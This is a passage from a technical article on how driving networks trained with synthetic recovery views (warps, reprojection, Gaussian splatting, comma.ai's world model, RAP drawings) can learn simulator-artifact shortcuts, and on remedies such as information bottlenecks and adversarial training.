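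The difference in completed routes is too large for the choice of routes to explain, although Codevilla and colleagues don't report repeating the training to measure how much the results vary. The truck figures are averages over three runs. Warp artifacts can't explain the improvement, because the researchers deliberately left shifts and rotations out of their image augmentation. A few minutes of real recoveries made the driving much more stable, without lane labels.

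#### Rendering a displaced camera

In a simulator, developers can get off-path views without disturbing the car. In CARLA, Jaeger and colleagues used a second virtual camera and moved it at every time step to a random position and angle within 1 m and 5 degrees of the usual ones. They trained the network on the displaced view half the time, recalculating the desired path from that camera's position.

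The scripted driver that produced these recordings follows the centre of the lane, so human-trajectory and lane-centre labels would be practically the same. If developers warped such images from a single camera, a network could infer the correction exactly from the artifact with either label. NVIDIA's change of label works only because people drive imprecisely, so developers using a scripted driver would have to add variation to its path or, like Jaeger and colleagues, avoid the warp.

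Collisions with fixed objects are a useful measure of lane keeping in CARLA because these objects stand only outside the lanes. The displaced camera reduced these collisions by a factor of about five in new towns and nearly three in training towns. The overall driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, improved less clearly. It rose from 43 to 49 in new towns, where scores varied by 6 to 8 points between training runs, and from 57 to 66 in training towns, where they varied by 3 to 4 points.

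The benefit also depended on the navigation input. These networks received navigation points in the lane centre, which helped them return to the lane. A version that received only commands such as "turn right" gained little from the displaced camera. Its driving score rose from 32 to 35, and it strayed far from the route slightly more often. Removing the warp therefore doesn't ensure that a network will learn to recover.

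A network also tends to learn corrections only for deviations no larger than those in its training data. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *LEAD* that a later CARLA system, trained with small changes of viewpoint, still had trouble returning to the route after larger deviations. They suggest adding closed-loop training, such as DAgger or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). For real roads, this usually requires a simulator that can produce the view from wherever the car ends up, and a fixed set of cameras can't supply those images.

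## Limiting what the network can encode about the image

comma.ai's resimulator can show the view from wherever the car ends up, but only with artifacts. The company didn't want to depend on labelled lane edges, as NVIDIA's remedy does, and it thought it would be incredibly hard to build a simulator without obvious artifacts. In 2021 it left the artifacts in the images and tried to make the network blind to them.

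### Two networks trained separately

comma.ai's driving model has two parts. A vision network reduces the camera images to a feature vector of 1,024 numbers, and a smaller policy network turns those numbers into a path. comma.ai trained them in three steps:

1. Train both parts on recorded, unwarped video to predict the human's path, with a penalty on the amount of information in the feature vector.
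2. Freeze the vision network, so that its weights no longer change, and discard the policy network.
3. Train a new policy network in the noisy resimulator, still with human-trajectory labels.

The new policy network receives the warped images only as 1,024 features. If those features contain no information about the warp, the network has to determine the path from what they retain about the road. Step 1 needs the penalty because comma.ai found that features trained without it still contained information about the warp.

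### The KL penalty

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(z)\,\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,dz$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the standard version of the method, the vision network doesn't output fixed features for an image $x$. It outputs a distribution $p(z|x)$, usually a mean and a standard deviation for each feature, and the software draws the features at random from it. Training then minimises

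$$L_{\text{path}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(z|x)\,\|\,q(z))\big]$$

where $L_{\text{path}}$ is the error in the predicted path, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $q(z)$ is a reference distribution that doesn't depend on the image. comma.ai used a unit Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every feature.

A feature that follows the reference distribution whatever the image costs nothing and carries no information. If an image moves the feature's mean to 1 and narrows its standard deviation to 0.5, the cost is about 1.2 bits. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap from the Information Bottleneck Perspective*, a paper on robot control, show why the average cost limits the information that the features $Z$ carry about the input $X$:

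$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(z|x)\,\|\,q(z))\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(z)\,\|\,q(z))$$

The last term can't be negative, so the information is never more than the average penalty. This kind of limit is called an information bottleneck. The network keeps a detail only if it improves the predicted path enough to outweigh the penalty it adds.

### Why the video must be unwarped and the vision network frozen

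The human's path in recorded video doesn't depend on how the software might later warp the image. Blur and leaning posts occur in real photographs, but they rarely help to predict the path. The penalty therefore pushes the vision network to ignore them, and comma.ai hoped it would then also ignore them in warped images.

The same penalty would have the opposite effect if comma.ai trained the vision network in the resimulator. There, the warp predicts the label, and it is very cheap to encode. Identifying a sideways shift between 1 m left and 1 m right to the nearest 10 cm takes only

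$$\log_2 20 \approx 4.3 \text{ bits}$$

Describing the lane well enough to find the human's path probably takes far more, so a penalty on information would favour the shortcut.

Freezing the vision network prevents it from learning this shortcut later. If it kept learning in step 3, training would adjust it to help the policy network predict the labels, and it could start encoding the warp again.

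### A limit of about 700 bits

comma.ai replaced the KL penalty in November 2022, with the release described in *openpilot 0.9.0*. The old penalty had two problems. Its strength needed careful tuning, and it limited information only on average. An average of 70 bits per frame, for example, allows 50 bits for nine frames and 250 for the tenth.

The new bottleneck rescales the feature vector to a fixed length and adds random noise during training:

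$$z = \sqrt{n\,\mathrm{SNR}}\;\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $x$ is the vector before the noise is added, $n$ is the number of features, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average squared size of a feature divided by the variance of the noise. Without the rescaling, the network could overcome the noise by making all its features larger.

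Information theory calls this a Gaussian channel. Its capacity, the most information it can carry per frame, is

$$C = \frac{n}{2}\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR})$$

comma.ai chose the ratio to give a capacity of about 700 bits. If the vector still had 1,024 features, as in 2021, each could carry about 0.68 bits, which requires a ratio of

$$2^{2 \times 0.68} - 1 \approx 1.6$$

The noise would then be almost as large as a typical feature value. If the same total were split among only 128 features, each could carry about 5.5 bits and would be much more precise, with a signal-to-noise ratio of nearly 2,000.

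The limit constrains the policy network only if the software also adds the noise in step 3, while the policy network learns. Otherwise, the policy network could use differences between features that the noise would have hidden.

### How a warp can still get through

The warp can be encoded in only a few bits, far fewer than a 700-bit limit allows. Whether the features encode the warp depends mostly on what the vision network learned in step 1.

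The noise may hide little of the effect of warping an image. With 1,024 features and a ratio of 1.6, the vector is about 40 times as long as the standard deviation of the noise in any one direction. If a warp turned the vector by only 10 degrees, its tip would move by about seven of these standard deviations. Given the unwarped vector for comparison, a policy network could easily detect the change in a single frame. Normally it lacks this reference, because the vector also changes with the scene, so a warp is harder to detect if its effect resembles that of an ordinary change of scene.

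Memory weakens the limit further because the network can average a feature over several frames. A warp changes slowly as the car drifts, while the noise is presumably drawn afresh for every frame. If the warp's effect on a feature stays the same for ten frames, averaging the feature over them raises its signal-to-noise ratio from 1.6 to 16 and the information it can carry from 0.68 to about 2 bits.

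This may matter for comma.ai, whose 2021 policy network used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which carries a compressed memory from frame to frame. In *openpilot 0.9.0*, comma.ai replaced the GRU with a layer that receives a fixed-length history of features. According to the company, this made the model quicker to react and "less prone to cheating". It doesn't explain or quantify the claimed reduction in cheating.

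Neither bottleneck directly trains the vision network to treat warped and unwarped images alike, because step 1 uses no warped images. Some artifacts, such as an empty strip with a flat fill, may look unlike anything in the recordings. A feature could stay near zero on every recorded image, and so add almost nothing to the KL penalty, but become large when the strip appears. Training neither encourages nor discourages such a feature. The method therefore doesn't guarantee comma.ai's claim that the 2021 features contained only information relevant to planning on unwarped images.

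#### An artifact that real driving makes useful

A bottleneck is likely to keep cues that are useful on real roads, even if a simulator reproduces them incorrectly. For example, a car's nose dips when it brakes, so the camera's pitch helps predict what the driver is doing. comma.ai's simulator could slow the car without tilting the camera correctly.

comma.ai found that networks in openpilot's experimental mode, which controls speed as well as steering, often failed to settle at a sensible highway speed. They might continue at 55 mph on a long, empty road because they had started at that speed. The company concluded that the networks were exploiting the unrealistic pitch. Experimental mode arrived in the same release as the 700-bit bottleneck, so the bottleneck evidently didn't prevent the problem.

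After comma.ai began simulating realistic pitch, two of six test runs reached a good speed, compared with none of nine before. If the change had made no difference, both successes would still fall among the six later runs about one time in seven. Pitch also may not have been the only cause of the speed problem, since *openpilot 0.11*, a later release post, attributes it to the simulator's inability to show large changes in speed.

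### What the bottleneck may discard

A bottleneck strong enough to remove artifacts can also remove details that the car needs, such as its exact position in the lane. If comma.ai's thought experiment is right, this position does little to help predict the human's path, so the vision network could save bits by leaving it out. But the policy network needs it to correct a drift.

The features must have kept enough information about lane position, because comma.ai reports that the resulting model worked on real roads as well as in simulation. Predicting the path gave the network a reason to encode this information, since the car's heading relative to the lane strongly affects the path and drivers eventually return towards the centre. Later versions had another reason. The vision network described in *openpilot 0.11* also learns to predict lane lines and road edges, although openpilot now displays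 these predictions without steering by them.

The KL penalty works against rare details. Signalling whether something is present takes at least 1 bit per frame on average if it appears in half of all frames, or 2 bits per appearance. If it appears in one frame in a thousand, the average falls to 0.011 bits per frame, or about 11 bits per appearance. The network will therefore keep the rare detail only if each appearance improves the predicted path nearly six times as much as an appearance of the common one. It might discard an unusual arrangement of traffic cones, even though missing it could cause a crash.

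comma.ai's release notes, *github commaai/openpilot v0.9.0*, suggest that the earlier bottleneck had discarded too much. They report that the new one increased the information in the features tenfold, to about 700 bits, and that this made the model "dramatically more accurate". The earlier features must have carried only about 70 bits. But the same release also changed the simulator and the way the policy network used past frames, and the notes give no accuracy figures for any of these changes alone.

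### How well the remedy works

No one appears to have published a comparison of the same driving network trained in a resimulator with and without a bottleneck. comma.ai's account from 2021 comes closest. Networks without a bottleneck never recovered on the road, but the model trained with frozen, penalised features did. The company shipped that model to users, so it must at least have steered acceptably. However, its developers made two changes at once, adding the penalty and freezing a vision network trained on unwarped video, and they gave no measurements for either. The later tests by Goff and colleagues also lacked a simulator-trained network without a bottleneck.

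*Towards Learning Generalizable Driving Policies from Restricted Latent Representations* (2021) compares, in simulation, driving networks with and without a frozen bottleneck. It tests whether compressed features remain useful on unfamiliar road layouts, such as roundabouts for a network trained on highways and intersections, but the networks had no image-warping artifacts to exploit.

comma.ai did not rely on the bottleneck alone. By the 0.9.0 release, its simulator used estimated depth instead of a flat-world warp, and the company tested its networks with different depth-estimation algorithms from those used in training. A network that had learned the quirks of one algorithm should do worse with another. This check is easy to run, but it would miss artifacts that all the algorithms share, such as reflections that stay fixed to the road.

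*openpilot 0.11* describes only two ways to stop a network from cheating in a hand-coded simulator: adding more hand-coded rules to the simulator or putting bottlenecks on the network's features. Any improvement to the driving network therefore risked more cheating, which limited the improvements comma.ai could make. The post doesn't specify which ones it had to give up. Possible examples are a more capable vision network, which might detect fainter artifacts, and a higher information limit, which might let more of them through.

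The word "only" is too strong, since NVIDIA reduced its networks' reliance on artifacts by changing the labels. But a company that uses human-trajectory labels and trains in a resimulator faces a choice close to the one comma.ai describes. The post also promoted a new simulator, so comma.ai had a reason to stress the old method's faults. Still, the company had used bottlenecks in a shipped product for years, which makes its admission that they held the work back somewhat credible.

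### Other ways to keep the warp out of the features

#### Frozen features from other tasks

Developers can also freeze a vision network trained for another purpose. *Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments* (2020) does this for an indoor robot. The robot's vision network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The researchers trained it on real images and froze it so that the robot's controller would not overfit to the look of simulated images. But unlike comma.ai's vision network, which only has to retain what helps predict a path, an autoencoder has to retain whatever helps it reconstruct the picture, including the angle of a pole.

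Freezing the vision network doesn't necessarily make a driving network less accurate. *FROST-Drive* (2026) took its vision network from a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters and trained only the later layers to drive. On Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving, this network significantly outperformed one whose vision network was fine-tuned on driving data. The two vision networks also came from different sources, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. Frozen features may still contain traces of a warp, since Ramos and colleagues found traces of resizing and compression in the features of large image-text models. Freezing stops a network from learning to encode more about the warp, but it doesn't remove what the features already contain.

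#### Simplifying the image first

*Real-to-Virtual Domain Unification for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2018) simplifies the image before it reaches the steering network. A generative network redraws each real photograph in the plain style of a driving simulator, keeping the lane markings but replacing scenery and changing light with a uniform background. With the same training data and steering network, steering predictions were more accurate from the redrawn images than from the originals. The paper explains this as a kind of information bottleneck, since the redrawn images contain less information that is irrelevant to steering.

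For warped images, this approach could remove leaning poles along with the rest of the roadside. It might not remove traces of the warp in the road surface, and the generative network could add new traces that depend on the warp. The result is also about the accuracy of steering predictions, which is a poor guide to whether a car will recover from a drift.

#### Training against a warp detector

A more direct approach is adversarial training. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the warp from the features, while the vision network learns to predict the path and make the adversary fail. If $L_{\text{warp}}$ is the adversary's error, the vision network minimises

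$$L_{\text{path}} - \lambda L_{\text{warp}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight it gives to hiding the warp. Unlike comma.ai's bottleneck, this method trains on warped images and penalises the unwanted information specifically. Minderer and colleagues used a related idea when they trained a lens to erase planted cues from photographs, though not for driving.

In driving, the road also reveals the warp. In the earlier example, the software's sideways shifts have a standard deviation of 40 cm and the human's position in the lane has one of 20 cm. A network that could see only the car's position relative to the lane, and no artifacts, could still predict 80% of the variance in the shift. An adversary that removed every trace of the shift would therefore remove the lane position too, and the car could no longer correct a drift. This overlap also makes it harder to interpret comma.ai's finding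 that its unpenalised features revealed the warp, because features free of artifacts would also reveal much of it.

One solution is to give the adversary the car's true lane position, so that the vision network is penalised only for what its features reveal beyond that position. But this requires labelled lane edges, and a developer who has those can use NVIDIA's lane-centre labels instead. If the car has side cameras, the developer could work without labels by warping the centre camera's image to a side camera's position and training the vision network to produce the same features for the warped image and the side camera's real image. Both images show the car in the same place relative to the lane, so the network could satisfy this requirement without discarding the lane position.

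## Replacing the warp with better image synthesis

comma.ai's bottleneck leaves artifacts in the training images and tries to keep them out of the network's features. Another approach is to produce better images in the first place. comma.ai replaced its flat-world warp with depth reprojection and later with a generative network, while other groups reconstruct whole streets in 3D.

More realistic images may not remove the shortcut, because a network can still use any flaw that grows with the distance from the recorded path. Cruder images would be safer if their flaws didn't vary with that distance.

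### Depth reprojection

A reprojective simulator needs a recorded frame, an estimated distance for every pixel, and the new camera position. Take a pixel $u$ columns to the right of the image centre and $v$ rows below the horizon, with an estimated distance of $\hat{Z}$. The software places it in 3D at

$$X = \frac{u\hat{Z}}{f}, \qquad Y = \frac{v\hat{Z}}{f}, \qquad Z = \hat{Z}$$

where $X$ is the distance to the right of the camera, $Y$ the distance below it, and $f$ the focal length in pixels. If the camera moves $s$ metres to the right, the software subtracts $s$ from $X$ and projects the point back into the image. It lands in column

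$$u' = \frac{f(X-s)}{\hat{Z}} = u - \frac{fs}{\hat{Z}}$$

Goff and colleagues explain that the software can fill the gaps by drawing on earlier frames as well as the current one, and that it inpaints whatever is still missing.

Warping with estimated depth produces much smaller errors than the flat-world warp. If a pole stands 20 m away, the camera moves half a metre, and the depth estimate is 10% too large, the depth-based warp misplaces the pole by 0.13 degrees, or about half a pixel at the resolution of early PilotNet images. The flat-world warp treats a point on the pole halfway between its foot and the horizon in the image as road 40 m away, misplacing it by 0.7 degrees, or nearly three pixels.

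The errors are also less consistent. The flat-world warp tilts every pole by the same angle, whereas a depth estimate may be too large for one pole and too small for the next. A network would have to combine many small displacements to measure the shift, unless the depth estimates had a systematic bias.

Reprojection makes the cue fainter, but the cue still correlates with the label because its errors grow with the shift from the recorded path and disappear when there is no shift.

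Reprojection also assumes that the rest of the scene doesn't react to the simulated car. If the car swerves towards a neighbouring lane, a real driver there might brake or move over, but the recorded one carries on. comma.ai nevertheless shipped networks trained this way, for steering in openpilot 0.8.15 and for speed in 0.9.0.

### Reconstructing the scene with Gaussian splatting

3D Gaussian splatting builds a model of the whole street instead of altering one frame at a time. The model is a huge collection of soft-edged, semi-transparent blobs, each with its own position, shape, colour and opacity. To draw a pixel, the software sorts the blobs along the line of sight by distance and blends their colours:

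$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of the $i$-th blob and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity along that line, so an opaque blob hides everything behind it. The software draws the views that the recording car photographed, compares them with the photographs, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. It can then draw the street from positions that no camera occupied.

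Reconstructions are less accurate away from the recorded path because the recording car usually drove down the street only once. A blob in the wrong place can still match the photographs taken along that path, but from the side it looks like a smudge. *FlexDrive* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared seven reconstruction methods on recordings from the company Waymo, using FID, a score for how much the statistics of two sets of images differ, where lower is better. All seven methods scored worse 2 m from the recorded path than 1 m from it. In static scenes, the score rose from 85 to 120 for the original Gaussian splatting method and from 62 to 86 for the paper's own method, also called FlexDrive.

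Zhou and colleagues warn that FID is unreliable here because they had real photographs only from the recorded path, and even a perfect view from 2 m away would differ somewhat from those. They therefore ran a second test in the CARLA simulator, where they could place extra cameras 3 m to the side to capture the true view. The typical pixel error, converted from the paper's signal-to-noise scores, was about 11% of the full brightness range for the original method and about 5% for FlexDrive. The test covered only one distance, so it can't show how fast the error grows as the camera moves farther from the path.

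FlexDrive improves off-path views by checking them against the real photographs. The software places each pixel of a photograph in 3D and calculates where it would appear from a random viewpoint nearby. It then draws those points from the new viewpoint, ignoring anything in front of them, and puts the pixels back in their original order. The result should match the photograph, and the software uses any difference to adjust the blobs. This method can't supply the colour of a surface that the car's cameras never recorded.

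A reconstruction helps prevent the shortcut because software can use it to render views from the recorded path as well as away from it. Developers can then train only on rendered images, so on-path and off-path images share a general look. Image quality still drops with distance from the recorded path, so the network can infer from blur roughly how far the car has strayed, but not to which side.

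That protects less than it seems to, because a network can infer the side from the road and the distance from the blur. On a real road, where the images stay sharp, such a network would estimate the distance as zero and make no correction.

### Driving world models

A driving world model generates video without an explicit 3D model of the street. The version that comma.ai describes in *openpilot 0.11* works in four steps:

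1. A compressor turns each pair of wide and narrow camera images into 16,384 numbers, a twelfth of the original amount.
2. A network with 2 billion parameters receives two seconds of past frames in this form, one second of future frames, and the movement that the simulated car should make.
3. The network starts the next frame as random noise and turns it into a compressed image in 15 steps. It repeats this frame by frame, at five frames per second, for up to seven seconds.
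4. A decoder turns the compressed frames back into images.

comma.ai trained the network on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. Besides images, the world model predicts the path that the car should take, which serves as the training label for the driving network.

The future frames are needed to produce the labels. Given only past frames, a world model trained on human driving doesn't recover from a drift, and a driving network trained on human driving has the same weakness. Goff and colleagues therefore also give the world model frames from where the recorded car was a little later, and it predicts a path that converges on that position. They call this future anchoring.

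The best argument for world models as a remedy is that the same generator produces every simulated frame, whether the car is on the recorded path or not. The images can flicker or lose detail, but these flaws have no fixed geometric relation to the recorded path, unlike the errors in a warp or a reprojection.

Image quality could still be indirectly linked to how far the car is off course. Each generated frame becomes part of the input for the next, so errors can build up over time, and comma.ai adjusted the training to make the model more robust to them. The car's deviation also builds up. According to *openpilot 0.10.3*, the artificial disturbances that push the simulated car off course now start at zero, which training with the world model required. The first frames of a simulated stretch therefore show the car on course and have had the least time to accumulate errors. A network could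 learn that slightly degraded images typically mean a larger deviation, although they wouldn't show which side the car had drifted to.

A world model may also generate worse images of views from a car far out of its lane, because recordings of human driving contain few such views. Image quality would then depend on how far the car is from where people normally drive.

A world model can also fail to move the car as far as requested. comma.ai tested this by requesting a deviation of 1 m to either side in both simulators. It describes the reprojective simulator's movement as perfect and presents the world model's as accurate by comparison. According to estimates from a separate network that infers the car's movement from the generated video, the movement matched requests much more closely when the world model used guidance, a technique that amplifies the request's effect on each frame.

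Such mismatches would matter if the label came from the requested position. If the video showed a shift of 80 cm but the label assumed 1 m, a prediction based on the visible road would not match the label, and the network would reduce its error by finding another cue. comma.ai removed this conflict by no longer giving the world model the car's measured position, so the model has to infer the position from the images.

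comma.ai reports that average image quality improves with more data and a larger model, but it gives no figures for how quality varies with distance from the recorded path.

### comma.ai's comparison of the two simulators

Goff and colleagues compared three networks: one trained only on recorded driving, one in the reprojective simulator, and one in the world model. They ran the lane-centre tests in MetaDrive and also checked whether each network could complete a lane change. openpilot users then drove with the two simulator-trained networks.

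| Training | Lane-centre tests passed | Lane changes completed | Error on human trajectories | Distance driven with system engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 | Not tested |
| Reprojective simulator | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 | 48.10% |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 | 52.49% |

Networks trained with either simulator learned to recover. Since they passed the tests, they did not rely entirely on the training artifacts, but a network that relied on them partly might still have passed, because even a weak correction can bring a car back given enough time.

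A developer who chose the network with the lowest error on human trajectories would have picked the one that failed 19 of the 24 lane-centre tests.

The table can't show whether better images reduced shortcut learning, because both simulator-trained networks also had the 700-bit bottleneck. Both passed nearly every test, so the network trained in the world model could not have scored much higher than the one trained with reprojection. To isolate the effect of the images, comma.ai would have had to train a network in each simulator without the bottleneck.

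The engagement figures from the 500 openpilot users differ by 4.4 percentage points, but engagement is a weak measure of the shortcut. A driver may leave the system on and nudge the wheel when the car drifts, so a network that recovers poorly may not lose much engagement. The world-model network's higher figure suggests that drivers liked it at least as well, but the reason could be smoother steering or something else unrelated to artifacts.

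### The change of simulator in openpilot

comma.ai moved its product to the world model in stages. In *openpilot 0.9.9*, it kept the reprojective simulator but trained the driving network at 5 frames per second instead of 20, because the world model produces only 5. The company expected little change in driving and wanted to check that the rest of the training still worked.

In the next stage, *openpilot 0.10* (2025), the world model now supplied the labels, while the images still came from reprojection. Earlier networks had predicted where a human would be driving, and a hand-coded planner worked out how to get there. The new labels start at the car's current position and converge on the human's path.

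The incentive for the shortcut remained after that change because the label still depended on how far the simulated car was from the recorded path, and the reprojected images could still reveal that distance.

For the same release, comma.ai passed the reprojected training images through the world model's compressor to find out whether the detail lost in compression would make the driving network worse. It describes the loss as negligible. This is some evidence that the network responds similarly to compressed and original images, but comma.ai gives no figures for the steering. Compression may also have removed some of the faint traces that interpolation leaves, but comma.ai did not use the test to look for artifacts.

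In *openpilot 0.11*, the world model supplied both the images and the labels. *comma.ai openpilot*, an outside summary of the system, dates the release to 17 March 2026. comma.ai believes it was the first robotics system shipped to real users after training entirely in a learned simulator. The published improvements mainly concern speed. The network settles at a suitable highway speed more reliably, and drivers use Experimental mode more. A video also shows the network recovering from disturbances better as training goes on. That video comes from the world model, so it doesn't rule out that the network relies on the world model's artifacts.

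comma.ai argues in the release post that a driving network won't cheat as long as it is smaller than the simulator. Size seems the wrong safeguard. A network doesn't have to understand how a simulator works to use one of its flaws, and ALVINN learned to use the length of a smear with only four or five hidden units. A larger simulator may have fewer flaws, but what matters is whether the remaining ones predict the label.

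Theory gives another reason for doubt. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that a learned simulator never matches reality perfectly, however much data it learns from and however large it is. Reinforcement learning then finds and exploits the errors that remain. They propose choosing the simulator $\widehat{M}$ by its worst case:

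$$\min_{\widehat{M}}\max_{\pi}\left|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\widehat{M})\right|$$

Here $M$ is the real world, $\pi$ is a way of behaving, and $V_\pi$ is the total reward it earns. In the best simulator, every behaviour earns close to the reward it would earn in reality. In experiments on control tasks, this approach reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the situations that mattered most for the reward.

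openpilot's network copies labels instead of seeking rewards, so it has no direct incentive to steer into situations where the simulator is wrong. It can still use an error as a cue when one appears. The objection to average accuracy therefore applies to driving too. A world model could score well on average image quality and still draw one small feature differently whenever the car is off course.

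### When only the off-path images are synthetic

Some developers keep real photographs for ordinary driving and add synthetic images only for recoveries. This can create a shortcut even if the synthetic images are equally good at every distance.

Suppose each photograph is labelled with the trajectory the human drove. None of these labels shows a recovery, even where the human was 20 cm off centre. A network can then learn to compute the correction from the road but apply it only when the image looks synthetic. It needs only one bit of information from the artifacts, namely whether the image is synthetic. On a real road every image looks real, so the network never applies the correction.

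This fault would be harder to find than the original shortcut. A probe would find the car's lane position in the features, and moving the lane lines in a synthetic image would change the steering correctly. The network would fail only when it had to steer a recovery from a real photograph.

Developers can prevent the shortcut by making on-path images synthetic too, as CARLA's displaced camera and comma.ai's world model do. Lane-centre labels would also help, because a photograph taken 20 cm off centre would then be labelled with a correction.

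### RAP's plain drawings

*RAP* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) argues that training images don't need to be realistic, since driving depends mainly on the shape of the scene and how traffic moves. Its software uses existing 3D annotations of driving recordings to draw lanes as lines, and vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights as coloured boxes, in perspective and usually on a black background. To create recovery examples, it shifts the car's recorded trajectory sideways and lengthways, adds random noise, and redraws the scene from the new positions.

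The drawings are crude, but the software draws them by the same rules at every position. With no depth errors to magnify or recorded pixels to stretch, it avoids the artifacts that grow with distance in a warp or a reconstruction. Adding realism could even hurt, since in one comparison, replacing the black background with a simple sky and ground raised the error in predicted trajectories from 0.91 to 1.33.

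The obvious remaining cue is whether an image is a drawing or a photograph. Feng and colleagues' full training set contained 85,000 on-path moments with both a photograph and a matching drawing. It also had 272,000 more drawings from the recording cars' own paths, 200,000 from the positions of other vehicles, and 8,500 recovery drawings. Only about 1.5% of the drawings were recovery examples, so a network that corrected its course whenever it saw a drawing would nearly always be wrong. For one benchmark, the researchers added only the paired images and the recovery drawings to the benchmark's own data, which raised the share of drawings that were recovery examples to about 9%.

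These on-path drawings remove most of the risk. But none of the photographs was a recovery example, so a network could still learn never to make a recovery when its input is a photograph.

RAP also defends against this directly by training the network adversarially against a classifier that distinguishes drawings from photographs. This is less likely to erase information about the car's lane position than training against a warp detector, because so few drawings show a car off course that lane position is a poor clue to whether an image is a drawing. The training also pulls the features of each photograph towards those of its matching drawing.

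Both measures reduced the error in predicted trajectories on 12,000 real images. With both in place, a network trained on half photographs and half drawings did better than one trained only on photographs. These results show that the network can learn about real scenes from drawings. They don't test recovery, because the test images came from ordinary driving.

#### A test with the same weakness

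Feng and colleagues tested the recovery examples separately on two versions of NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Adding 8,500 recovery drawings left the score on the first version unchanged at 92.5 but raised it on the second from 32.5 to 36.9. The second version has an extra stage in which the car has moved away from the recorded path, so that is where learning to recover should improve a network's score.

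However, the benchmark renders the images for that extra stage with Gaussian splatting, so its on-path images are real and its off-path images are synthetic, as in the training data that would teach the one-bit shortcut. A network that recovered only when an image looked synthetic could score higher on the second version without improving on the first. A real improvement in recovery is more likely, because the splatted images look very different from RAP's drawings and RAP's training discourages the network from telling drawings from photographs, but the score alone can't rule out the shortcut.

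Feng and colleagues compared how one trained network responds to a photograph and to a drawing of the same scene. In one example, the photograph showed a "Keep Left" sign that was missing from the annotations and therefore from the drawing. The network planned the correct path from the photograph and the wrong one from the drawing. This shows that it used details found only in photographs, but not whether a drawing by itself triggers a correction. Their paired images would be well suited to testing that, but the paper does not include such a test. On an ordinary stretch of road, the network should steer the same way for both images, and a consistent sideways difference would suggest that drawings trigger a correction.

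### Driving networks trained in reconstructed streets

Chitta (2026), in *World Modeling for Physical AI*, describes World Engine, which combines recorded driving with Gaussian splatting. Its developers first trained a network on a large collection of recordings to imitate human drivers. They also reconstructed scenes from recorded drives and used a separate model to generate dangerous traffic situations, such as cars cutting in. They then trained the network in these situations with reinforcement learning.

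If the second stage uses only reconstructed images, the network can't use their synthetic look to detect that the car is off course. It could still use blur that increases with distance from the recorded path. Reinforcement learning has no recovery labels, but the network can still learn to use any cue that increases its reward by helping it avoid driving errors.

The resulting network drove 200 km in Shanghai without a manual intervention, some of it in rain, poor light or construction zones. A car that never corrected its drift would probably have needed help much sooner. But if interventions occur at random at a constant rate, driving 200 km without one shows with 95% confidence only that the average distance between them is more than about 67 km.

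The drive also doesn't show in which stage the network learned to recover. Chitta considers imitation of recorded driving the main way to improve such networks, with reinforcement learning in a supporting role. The network may have learned lane keeping in the first stage and mostly learned about dangerous traffic in the second. Testing it on the road before and after the second stage, starting from the same off-centre positions, would show whether training in reconstructed streets strengthened or weakened its recovery.
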